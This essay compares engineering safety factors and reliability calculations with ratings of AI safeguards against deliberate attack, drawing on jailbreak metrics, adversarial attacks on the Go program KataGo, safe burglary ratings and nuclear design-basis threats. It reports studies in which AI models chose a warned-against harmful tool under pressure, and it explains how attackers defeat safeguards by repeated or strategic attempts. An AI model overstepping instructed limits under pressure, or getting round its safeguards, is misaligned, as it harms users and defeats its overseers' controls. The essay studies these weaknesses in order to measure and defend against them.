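# Safety margins for AI when an attacker chooses the load

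## What does a safety margin promise, and where are its loads assumed to come from?

A safety margin is the strength an engineer gives a structure beyond what its expected load requires. Engineers have long built margins into bridges and buildings, and design codes now specify how large they must be. People who build and study artificial intelligence have lately adopted the same vocabulary. Large language models, the AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, can also give dangerous help, for instance with weapons or with breaking into networks, and some users try hard to get it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls part of its protection against this a "safety margin", and several research groups measure how a model's behaviour holds up under rising "pressure". A claim that a model behaves well up to some level of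 pressure sounds like the load rating on a crane. Whether it offers the same assurance depends on the assumptions about load behind an engineer's margin.

### Load, resistance and the reserve between them

The load on a structure is whatever pushes it toward failure, and its resistance is the load at which it fails. On a footbridge, the load is the weight of the people crossing. If the engineer expects a crowd of 100 kilonewtons (about ten tonnes) and the bridge fails at 150, the safety factor is 150 divided by 100, or 1.5, and the safety margin is the difference, 50 kilonewtons. A margin can also be a distance, such as the minimum that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the following decade, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for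 parts under tension.

Engineers design structures to carry more than the expected load because, on the standard account that Hansson sets out, five things can go wrong. The load may be higher than anyone foresaw, the material may be worse, the theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect, the structure may fail in a way nobody knew about, or somebody may make a mistake. With enough measurements, an engineer can put probabilities on how crowds vary from day to day and steel from batch to batch, but there are no such statistics for an unknown failure mechanism or a design error. As Hansson points out, a calculation can hardly account for the possibility that it is wrong. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need probabilities to set priorities and judge whether a measure works, and safety factors to guard against dangers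 whose probability can't be meaningfully estimated.

A reserve of strength is only one way to make something safe. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, which removes the hazard; safety reserves; safe fail, such as a train that stops when its driver lets go of the handle; and procedural safeguards.

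### The calculation

For the part of the problem that probabilities can reach, structural engineers have a compact formula. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a textbook for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, starts from the margin *M* = *R* − *S*, where *R* is the resistance and *S* the load. Both are uncertain, so *M* is uncertain too, and the structure fails when *M* drops to zero or below. Suppose that *R* and *S* are independent of each other and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then *M* follows one as well. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean of *M* and zero:

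$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation, which measures spread. Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

The footbridge might have a mean load of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a mean resistance of 150 with a standard deviation of 15. The numerator is then 50 and the denominator is the square root of 225 + 400, which is 25, so β is 2. The probability of failure is 2.3%, or about one such bridge in 44. Strengthening the bridge to a mean resistance of 175 raises β to 3 and cuts the probability to 0.13%, or about one in 740.

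| Mean load (spread) | Mean resistance (spread) | Safety factor | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20) | 150 (15) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 100 (20) | 175 (15) | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| 100 (20) | 195 (15) | 1.95 | 3.8 | 0.007% |
| 100 (40) | 150 (15) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 12% |

The top and bottom rows have the same safety factor of 1.5, but in the bottom row the load varies twice as much and the bridge is five times as likely to fail. A buyer can therefore learn rather little from a safety factor alone. To know what it promises, the buyer also needs a description of the load, which somebody has to supply.

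### Where the loads come from

Design loads come mostly from records. For a load that varies over time, such as wind or snow, engineers collect the highest value from each year and fit a curve to these values. A common design value is the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, called the "50-year load". The name is a little misleading, because a building that stands for 50 years will more likely than not meet a heavier load. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a year's maximum stays below *x*, and years are independent, then the probability that it stays below *x* for *n* years running is *F*(*x*)ⁿ. For a 50-year load over 50 years, this gives 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the code has to add a margin above that load.

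In the Eurocodes, the European design standards, the additions are called partial factors. The engineer divides a cautious value of the resistance, one that 95% of specimens exceed, by one factor and multiplies the 2%-a-year load by another. The reduced resistance must be at least as large as the increased load. The code committees choose these factors so that ordinary structures reach a required reliability index. Köhler's examples use an index of 3.8, the third row of the table.

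The American code for loads on buildings, ASCE 7, shows how much measurement can go into one such number. For its 2022 edition, Bean, Maguire and colleagues, in *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, began with more than 236 million observations of snow at over 65,000 places in North America, some from the late 1800s. They threw out bad readings and short records, which left nearly 8,000 stations. For each station they fitted a distribution to the yearly maxima, then used simulation to combine it with the varying strength of a steel roof beam and find the design load that would bring the chance of failure down to 0.13% in 50 years. That chance corresponds to a reliability index of 3, the same as for the strengthened footbridge. At that level, Maguire, Bean and colleagues (2022) write in *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22*, one of some 10,000 American communities should see a roof fail under snow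 about once every three years.

The earlier edition multiplied the 50-year snow load by 1.6 everywhere. This was too much in some places and too little in others, and the bottom row of the table shows why. Minneapolis gets its snow steadily, so an extreme winter there is fairly close to a normal one. In Baltimore the snow usually melts between storms, and the rare bad year comes from a few huge snowfalls. The largest loads on record in the two cities are similar. But the new method raised Baltimore's design ground load from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, while the requirement for places like Minneapolis tended to fall.

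The snow records behind a figure like 0.13% cover well under 150 years, and in many places under 50, while the target amounts to one failure in more than 30,000 years. Bean and colleagues note that the design load nearly always exceeds any snow that the station has measured. The figure therefore depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data, and Hansson warns that measurements often cannot distinguish between two curves that agree in the middle and differ greatly at the ends. Bean and colleagues also count only the uncertainties that they consider most important, which are extreme snow on the ground, the conversion from ground to roof, and the strength of the beam. They do not count errors such as a welder's mistake. The extrapolation still has some basis, because next winter's snow comes from the same process as the winters on record, apart from the effects of a changing climate.

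### What the calculation takes for granted about the load

The formula is valid only if three things are true of the load. For snow, they are so obvious that engineers seldom have reason to mention them.

One assumption is that the load does not depend on the design. A stronger roof, for example, does not attract more snow. The assumption can fail even without ill will. Hansson gives the example of drivers who drove faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes. If strengthening the footbridge from 150 to 175 encourages people to crowd onto it, so that the mean load rises from 100 to 110, β is 2.6 instead of 3. The probability of failure is then 0.47%, more than three times what the designer intended.

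The calculation also assumes that the load doesn't depend on where the structure is weak. Snow falls on a roof regardless of which weld is bad. A weak beam and an unusually snowy winter are therefore treated as independent, and the failure probability is small in large part because the two seldom coincide.

The step from one year to *n* years, *F*(*x*)ⁿ, also treats each winter as an independent draw. If a roof survives one storm, the next storm is no more likely to load its weak points as a result.

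People who attack a structure can break all three assumptions, and engineers have not settled how far they are responsible for guarding against such attacks. Bridge builders have traditionally been responsible for whether the bridge stands up. Hansson asks whether a designer's duty of safety also extends to malevolent use by criminals or terrorists, but leaves the question open.

### What a pressure rating would claim

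A pressure rating applies the engineer's idea to AI. It is a claim that an AI system behaves as specified up to a stated level of pressure. A hypothetical example is "When an outsider makes up to 100 attempts per request, this model gives the forbidden help on fewer than one in a thousand of the requests on this list." A rating has to specify a scale for the load, a definition of failure, a threat model (who attacks, with what means, and for what purpose) and a probability. If any of these is missing, the rating no longer rules out any particular outcome.

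A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help, including training that teaches it to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. One kind of filter is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads a conversation and blocks what looks harmful. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how a less capable model answers instead when the classifiers on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 flag a request about a topic such as biology or hacking. This fallback is closer to safe fail than to a reserve of strength.

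Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer can also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. This band, the classifier margin, is what Anthropic means by "safety margin". A wider margin makes the developer more certain of catching harmful requests but also blocks more innocent users. Like an engineer's margin, it is a reserve against error, but its width is defined by which requests get blocked, not by how much effort an attacker needs to defeat the system.

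A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across a broad range of harmful requests. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, according to Anthropic, the field has no common standard for how severe a jailbreak is.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed within a stated number of attempts. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) explains that this rate averages yes-or-no verdicts on the answers the model happened to give. A refusal counts the same whether it was firm or the model could easily have complied. This is like judging a type of bridge by counting collapses, without measuring how close the surviving bridges came to collapsing.

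Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that the success rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack took. If ten attempts are allowed, a model broken on the first attempt and one broken on the tenth both score 100%. They propose measuring "computational pressure" instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of the model under attack and of any second model that helps write the prompts. They plot the share of successful attacks against this quantity and use the point at which half succeed as a numerical measure of resistance. Computational pressure is the closest thing so far to a load scale for language models.

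But an engineer would not rate a beam at the load that breaks half of all beams. For the first footbridge, that load is 150. The cautious Eurocode-style value, which 95% of such bridges exceed, is about 125, and the partial factor then lowers it further. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow for thresholds other than one half, so a stricter rating is possible in principle, but it would be hard to prove. Their larger benchmark has 200 harmful requests. If a model refused all 200, we could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 1.5%, and only if the 200 were a random sample of the requests it will meet. Structural engineers calculate their 0.13% from what they know about steel and snow rather than by breaking thousands of roofs, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will fail.

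Some pressure on AI systems resembles snow on a roof, in that it arises from ordinary use. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that could both complete it, one safe and one that the instructions warned against. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers increased the pressure in steps along six dimensions, including time, money and scarce resources. Models that mostly behaved well without pressure chose the harmful tool much more often under it, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 79%. When the harmful tool was given an innocent-sounding name, with the warnings unchanged, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Unlike a beam, which holds the same weight however the load is labelled, a model can fail far more often when only a label changes, so a single scale of pressure leaves out something important.

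*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes pressure that can come from the wording of a prompt, such as an invented emergency, or build up during a task as the permitted ways of finishing it become slower or stop working. Two systems that run on the same model may therefore face quite different pressure, so a rating would have to cover both the model and the setting where it is used.

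For loads of this kind, a developer could at least do what the snow engineers do and log how often real tasks bring tight deadlines or broken tools, fit a distribution, and design for its severe end. Sehwag and colleagues chose their pressure levels rather than drawing them from such a log, so their percentages measure how models respond to a load, not how often it occurs. They also exclude outside attackers from their threat model. An attacker chooses the load in a jailbreak, so records of past loads don't cover it.

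## What changes when someone chooses the load?

Computer security engineers have dealt with chosen loads for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham looked at cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for example, a cash machine and a bank confirm each other's identity. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because its designers have to assume that an opponent controls the network and can change any message. In effect, they are programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". One protocol from 1982 had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years. Another, which Needham helped design, lasted 17 years before a researcher showed how an outsider could pose as one of its users.

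In a foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", which goes wrong at random, with a computer attacked by somebody who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time. A program that can survive only random faults is reliable but not secure.

Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time, and the long history of safety factors supports them. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, drew a better distinction. Engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as those from floods and lightning, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose.

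An attacker can violate four engineering assumptions. Three are in the reliability formula, which treats the load as independent of the design, its weak points and earlier loads. The fourth, which engineers can usually make, is that a bad weld in one roof is little evidence of bad welds in others.

### The attacker studies the design

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) give the example of a checksum, a short number that a sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if noise on the line has garbled the message, the two numbers almost certainly differ. A typical 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in four billion. But someone who alters the message on purpose can also replace the checksum with one that fits, and then the check fails every time. Doubling the checksum's length would make it billions of times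 better against noise but wouldn't help against this attacker. A code that depends on a secret key does help.

Anderson and Needham report a similar mistake in prepayment electricity meters, for which customers buy tokens in a shop. One system protected the amount of credit on the token but not the price per unit, so a forged token with a very low price could keep a meter running almost forever. Stronger protection for the credit would have made no difference. Surveys of banks and electricity meters had found that most real security failures came from blunders like this one, and that attackers rarely bothered to break the encryption.

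An attacker who knows the design can cause more failures without any extra strength. Suppose a large number of the strengthened footbridges have a mean resistance of 175 (standard deviation 15) and face crowds that average 100 (standard deviation 20). If crowds and bridges meet at random, β is 3 and 0.13% of the bridges fail. If a saboteur knows how strong each bridge is, he can send the biggest crowd to the weakest bridge, the next biggest to the next weakest, and so on. The standard deviation of the margin then rises from 25 to 15 + 20 = 35, β drops to 2.1, and 1.6% of the bridges fail, which is twelve times as many with the same bridges and crowds.

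### The weakest direction

The saboteur above chose among bridges. An attacker can also choose among the ways of loading a single structure. Imagine one that can fail in 1,000 directions, each with its own resistance, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 175 and a standard deviation of 15. A load of 130 is three standard deviations below the mean, so in a direction picked at random it causes a failure with a probability of only 0.135%. But the structure withstands an attacker who is free to pick the direction only if all 1,000 resistances are above 130. The probability that at least one of them is not is

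$$1 - (0.99865)^{1000} \approx 74\%$$

The load is the same, and no part of the structure has become weaker. The table shows how the result depends on the number of directions. Its last column gives the median resistance of the weakest direction.

| Directions to choose from | Chance that a load of 130 breaks one | Typical resistance of the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 175 |
| 100 | 13% | 138 |
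| 1,000 | 74% | 127 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 103 |

Margins can still protect against an attacker who chooses the load. If the engineers raise the mean resistance in every direction by one seventh, from 175 to about 200, the chance that any of the 1,000 directions gives way under a load of 130 falls back to about 0.13%, which offsets the attacker's freedom to choose. The resistances may also be correlated, for instance because all the steel came from one batch. There are then in effect fewer independent directions, and the attacker gains less by choosing among them.

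But the repair works only if someone knows roughly how many directions there are and if resistance still follows the bell curve far out in the tail. For a language model, each direction is a text that a user might send. Nobody knows how many of these texts affect the model differently, and there is no reason to expect its resistance to follow a bell curve. It may have hardly any resistance in some directions.

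### Repeated attempts

An attacker who doesn't know where a safeguard is weak can still try repeatedly. If the safeguard fails at random on one attempt in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same formula applies to the 50-year load, but a roof faces only one winter a year. If its chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000 per winter, it would take almost 7,000 years to reach even odds of collapse. A program that sends a request every ten seconds makes 10,000 attempts in 28 hours. The attacker needs only one success, so the safeguard has to work every time.

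Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either side. If a model always gives the same refusal to the same prompt, sending it 10,000 times is no better than sending it once. But attackers remember what they have tried. Suppose exactly one direction in 1,000 is weak. An attacker who picks at random each time has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts, while one who never repeats a direction is certain to find it. Learning from near misses can shorten the search further. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compared ordinary and attacker-chosen loads on AI agents that must follow a company's rules. With ordinary simulated users, the better defences stayed ahead over repeated trials, but a strategic attacker got past even the best one within four trials more than 80% of the time.

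### One method for every copy

If 10,000 footbridges each have a 0.13% chance of failure, independently of one another, about 13 will fail, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. Exact copies of an AI model, however, share the same weaknesses. If there is a 0.13% chance that the model has a weakness that somebody will find, the average failure rate is the same as for the bridges, with about 13 expected failures among 10,000 copies, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

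In two of Anderson and Needham's cases, an attack spread from one person to others. A criminal found out how to use his own card to withdraw money from other people's accounts at one of Britain's largest banks. He taught others the trick, and the bank eventually had to redesign its security checks. A satellite television subscriber with a valid card posted data online that let other people unscramble a programme they had recorded. Attacks on pay television cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

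In both cases, the people who used the method needed far less skill than the person who found it. A threat model that assumes unskilled attackers can therefore go out of date on the day somebody publishes a method. But a developer can repair every copy it controls with a single update, while the owner of 10,000 bridges would have to send welders to each. How much this helps depends on whether the update removes a whole class of weaknesses or just the one people have found.

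### How KataGo lost

The best measurements of this come from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, an open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and programmers measure this search in "visits". At 64 visits a move, recent versions already play better than any human.

KataGo is still very strong against people who try to beat it at Go. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against it in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.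 Even so, he lost the first game badly and won the second by only four and a half points.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its neural network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's internal values. The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It exploited a mistake KataGo made about when to end the game. After the researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

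Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo produced a different attack. The new adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be about 58% to 84%.

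The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, yet it beats KataGo. This circle is a problem for a pressure rating, which needs loads that run from light to heavy. On any ordinary scale of playing strength, the adversary would count as a very light load, and a developer who tested KataGo against stronger and stronger opponents would never have found the problem. A margin of a seventh more strength would cover an unlucky draw from the tail of a bell curve, but not this weakness. KataGo's own estimates gave no warning either. For most of a typical lost game, it put its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

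One member of the team, a strong Go player, also learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Shin, playing ordinary Go, needed a two-stone head start himself. Other players who understood the idea adapted it to beat several other leading Go programs. The adversary's exact moves did not carry over well to programs it had not trained on, and it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

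### What the repairs achieved

KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it soon won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. The table shows how successful new attackers were against each defence, and includes the earlier results of Wang and colleagues. The December 2023 figures are also in *Beyond the Board* (2024),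 a summary by the research organisation FAR AI.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 (trained on ring positions) | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
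| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a clean trend, because the attackers differ in design and in how long they trained. But none of the defences brought the rate near zero against a new attacker with enough training. Against a fixed attacker, the defence worked well in every round of the arms race, and with a little search the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. In another test, a defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but after more training, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. KataGo would therefore have scored almost perfectly on a fixed list of known attacks, even though further training soon enabled the adversary to beat it in about nine games in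 ten.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on the discussion page for *Beyond the Board*. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. They also come in an enormous number of variants, which differ in the size of the ring, what lies inside it and the state of the surrounding groups. An adversary finds one or two of these variants more or less by accident and has no incentive to look for others. Training KataGo against that adversary fixes its play in those variants but not in the rest. Human players see all the variants as much the same, and a beginner can learn to avoid them.

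KataGo also had at least one weakness that didn't involve a ring. An attack in which it needlessly gives away two stones won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though more search largely fixed this weakness.

The published win rates stop at the network of May 2024. The KataGo training project has since improved the program, and in April 2026 it released a large new network that it calls very strong. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported that the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, thinks anyone can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the machine nine stones. Ke gave no win rates, so his claim is weak evidence about the newest network, but it agrees with the earlier experiments.

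### Finite budgets and a billion users

One reply is that real attackers have limited money and patience, so a structure only has to be strong in the directions they can afford to find. The Go experiments partly support this. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round version of KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate levelled off at 4% despite further training. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of the kind KataGo received in those nine rounds could plausibly make it too expensive to exploit.

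But the limit held only for that adversary. Another, with 26% of the computing power, won 42% of games against the same version at 65,536 visits. A claim such as "safe against anyone who uses less effort than this" depends on the easiest attack that exists, but an experiment can only show the easiest one found so far. The effort measured also covers only the search for an attack. After Wang and colleagues had found theirs, a human player needed only the game records to use it. The reply is right that a rating against attackers should be in units of effort, but the effort needed can fall to almost nothing once a method is public.

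Another reply is that ordinary use, at a large enough scale, also produces rare failures without any malice. If a billion people each send a model ten messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion messages will happen ten times a day. Ordinary users also weaken the assumptions about load when they rephrase a request after a refusal, pass on prompts that work or, like Hansson's drivers with better brakes, rely more on a system that seems safe. On this view, natural and chosen loads differ only in degree. Cahalan, who separated intelligent from unintelligent failures, adds that natural accidents are often orders of magnitude more common than malicious misuse, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer.

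Any text that an attacker sends could in principle come from an innocent user, but an attacker can make failures vastly more common. If a weakness shows up by accident in one game out of a million, an adversary that exploits it in 97% of its games has raised the failure rate almost a millionfold. A comment under *Go has been un-solved* estimates that rings made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games against itself before the developers added them deliberately. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Once online players knew what to look for, they began finding new variants of the ring.

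The harm from a failure can also depend on who receives the result. For some failures, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, an accident does as much harm as an attack, and a developer can estimate the risk from records of ordinary use. This isn't true of dangerous help, such as an explanation of how to build a weapon. A student who stumbles on a prompt that produces one will probably close the window, but an attacker who finds the same prompt has been looking for that answer.

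## How do security engineers rate things that are attacked on purpose?

Burglars also look for weak points, and manufacturers have long sold safes rated for burglary resistance. The label shows how many minutes the safe should withstand an attack, which a laboratory checks by having people try to break in.

### Minutes on a safe

UL, the American testing organisation formerly known as Underwriters Laboratories, defines classes of safe in its standard UL 687. The classes range from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6 in the published scope (UL, 2009). TL stands for tools, TR adds torches, and TX adds torches and explosives. The number after the hyphen is how many minutes the safe must resist the attack. Testers attack only the door and front face unless the class ends in X6, in which case they also attack the body.

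A safe earns a TL-15 rating if two testers can't open its door or make a hole of at least six square inches within 15 minutes. American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* lists the tools they may use, including hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet and drills of up to half an inch. For a TL-30 rating, they get 30 minutes and more tools, such as power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. According to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, the testers also have the manufacturing drawings and can take the safe apart beforehand. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a TL-30 test can take much longer than 30 minutes.

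These testers know about as much about the design as any burglar could, but the label covers only the directions they attacked. They don't attack the side walls of a TL-15 safe. Instead, the walls must be equivalent to at least an inch of steel of a stated strength, according to a catalogue from the manufacturer AmSec. A pass is also a weaker result than a probability of failure, because it means only that these testers could not get in within the time limit, and a more talented pair might have.

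Another requirement in AmSec's catalogue is that the safe weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it. This is mainly about time, because a burglar who can carry a safe away can work on it for as long as he likes.

### Why the minutes need an alarm

A shop that closes at eight on Friday evening and opens at eight on Monday morning is empty for 60 hours, which is 120 times the 30 minutes a TL-30 safe is rated to resist attack. The rating hardly matters unless an alarm detects the burglars and somebody responds.

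The engineer's margin *M* = *R* − *S* also applies here. Let *R* be the time the burglars still need when the alarm goes off, and *S* the time the police take to arrive. The burglars win if *M* is negative. Suppose they need another 30 minutes on average and the police take 20, each with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The reliability index β is then 10 divided by the square root of 50, or 1.4, and the burglars win about 8% of the time. If the alarm goes off only when they are halfway through, they need another 15 minutes. With the same standard deviations, they now win about 76% of the time although the safe is no weaker, so a better alarm can improve security more than thicker steel.

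Burglars can also influence how quickly the police respond. If they choose a night when the police take 30 minutes on average, their chance of success rises from 8% to 50%. But a long job puts burglars at greater risk of arrest, as Safe and Vault Store points out, and some will not try.

Resistance times from different tests are not interchangeable, because the tests may assume different attackers. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2014), which applies to products such as doors and windows, defines a threat by the attackers' tools, their number and the sophistication of the attack. In the current version, ASTM names "a spontaneous mob using readily available hand tools" as the main threat. Lasting 15 minutes against such a mob is much weaker evidence of security than lasting 15 minutes against two engineers who have studied the drawings.

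### A lock that passed its tests

A product can pass every test in its standard and still be easy to break. In the 2000s, British burglars learned a quick way to defeat a type of cylinder lock that was common on plastic-framed doors. The method needed little skill, and its use spread. Many of these cylinders were certified, but the tests then in force covered drilling and several other attacks, not this one.

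British trade and standards bodies responded with a new specification, TS 007, whose highest grade for cylinders requires resistance to the method. This helped people who bought new locks, but the cylinders already in doors were as weak as before, and householders had to replace them one at a time. The new test also came after the burglaries, much as KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions only after researchers had found the attack.

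### The attacker a nuclear plant must stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can't wait for break-ins at nuclear plants before it updates its tests, so it describes an attacker, called the design-basis threat, that each plant must be able to stop. This threat is similar to a design load. Such descriptions have been in the Commission's regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

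The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to target. They may come in several groups through several entrances, create diversions, and carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. An insider may help them by disabling alarms or joining the fighting. A plant must also be ready for vehicle bombs on land or water, an internal threat and a cyber attack. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers. Such details are classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012). Secrecy helps because an attacker who knew how many people a plant was ready for could bring more.

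The assumed attacker can also be wrong. In the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the design-basis threat for nuclear plants was a team of three with one insider, who supplied information but did not join the assault. This assumed that intelligence agencies would detect a larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. The attacks of September 11, 2001 involved nearly 20 people who were willing to die. The plants had not changed, but the attacker in the regulations no longer looked like the worst a plant should expect. Engineers revise a snow load when new winters change the statistics, but a single event overturned this estimate because it rested on assumptions about what people would do.

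The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered stronger protection in April 2003 and later turned similar requirements into a general rule (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007). Congress had told it to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams and threats from the air. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the new rule covered attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

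The government is responsible for much of what lies beyond the design-basis threat. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a plant's operator need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The commission left active defence against aircraft to the military and the agencies in charge of aviation security. For nuclear power, this settles the question Hansson left open about how far a designer must guard against malevolent use. Whoever is legally responsible, the outcome of an attack too large for the plant's guards depends on whether outside help arrives in time.

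### Mock attacks and weaker requirements

To check that a plant could stop the attacker described on paper, the commission requires "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock force attacks the plant. These test the alarms, barriers and guards together. A plant must detect attackers, assess what they are doing, intercept them and neutralise them, and a failure at any step can make the others useless.

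On April 3, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to revise its security inspections, which will need about half the previous resources, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The mock attacks will continue, but plants will contribute more to developing the scenarios, which the commission still reviews and approves. A plant's staff know its layout best and can help make an attack realistic. They also have an interest in passing, so the value of the exercise now depends more on how critically the commission reviews the scenarios.

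The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would change the standard that plants must meet from "high assurance" of protection to "reasonable assurance". The commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. Neither phrase corresponds to a number, whereas the American snow loads are based on one (0.13% in 50 years).

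The proposal would also let operators analyse whether the design-basis attacker could destroy any set of equipment whose loss would release more radiation than a stated dose. If the attacker could not, even with no guards and no emergency action by staff, the plant would be exempt from most of the physical protection rule for reactors. This favours what Möller and Hansson call inherently safe design. It also makes the result depend more on the description of the attacker. If that description is too mild, operators could wrongly conclude that a plant needs no guards.

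### Could security be measured like reliability?

Each of these ratings applies to one kind of product and one kind of attack. In the early 1990s, a group of British researchers looked for something more general. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that the official security levels of the time graded computers by the safeguards their designers had included. A system with more safeguards would probably be harder to break into, but nobody could infer from its level how it would behave under attack. Reliability engineers could estimate how long a system would run before it failed, and Littlewood and colleagues wanted an equivalent for security. Their analogy pairs these terms:

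| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault in the system | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| The way people use the system | Normal use plus the attackers and their behaviour |
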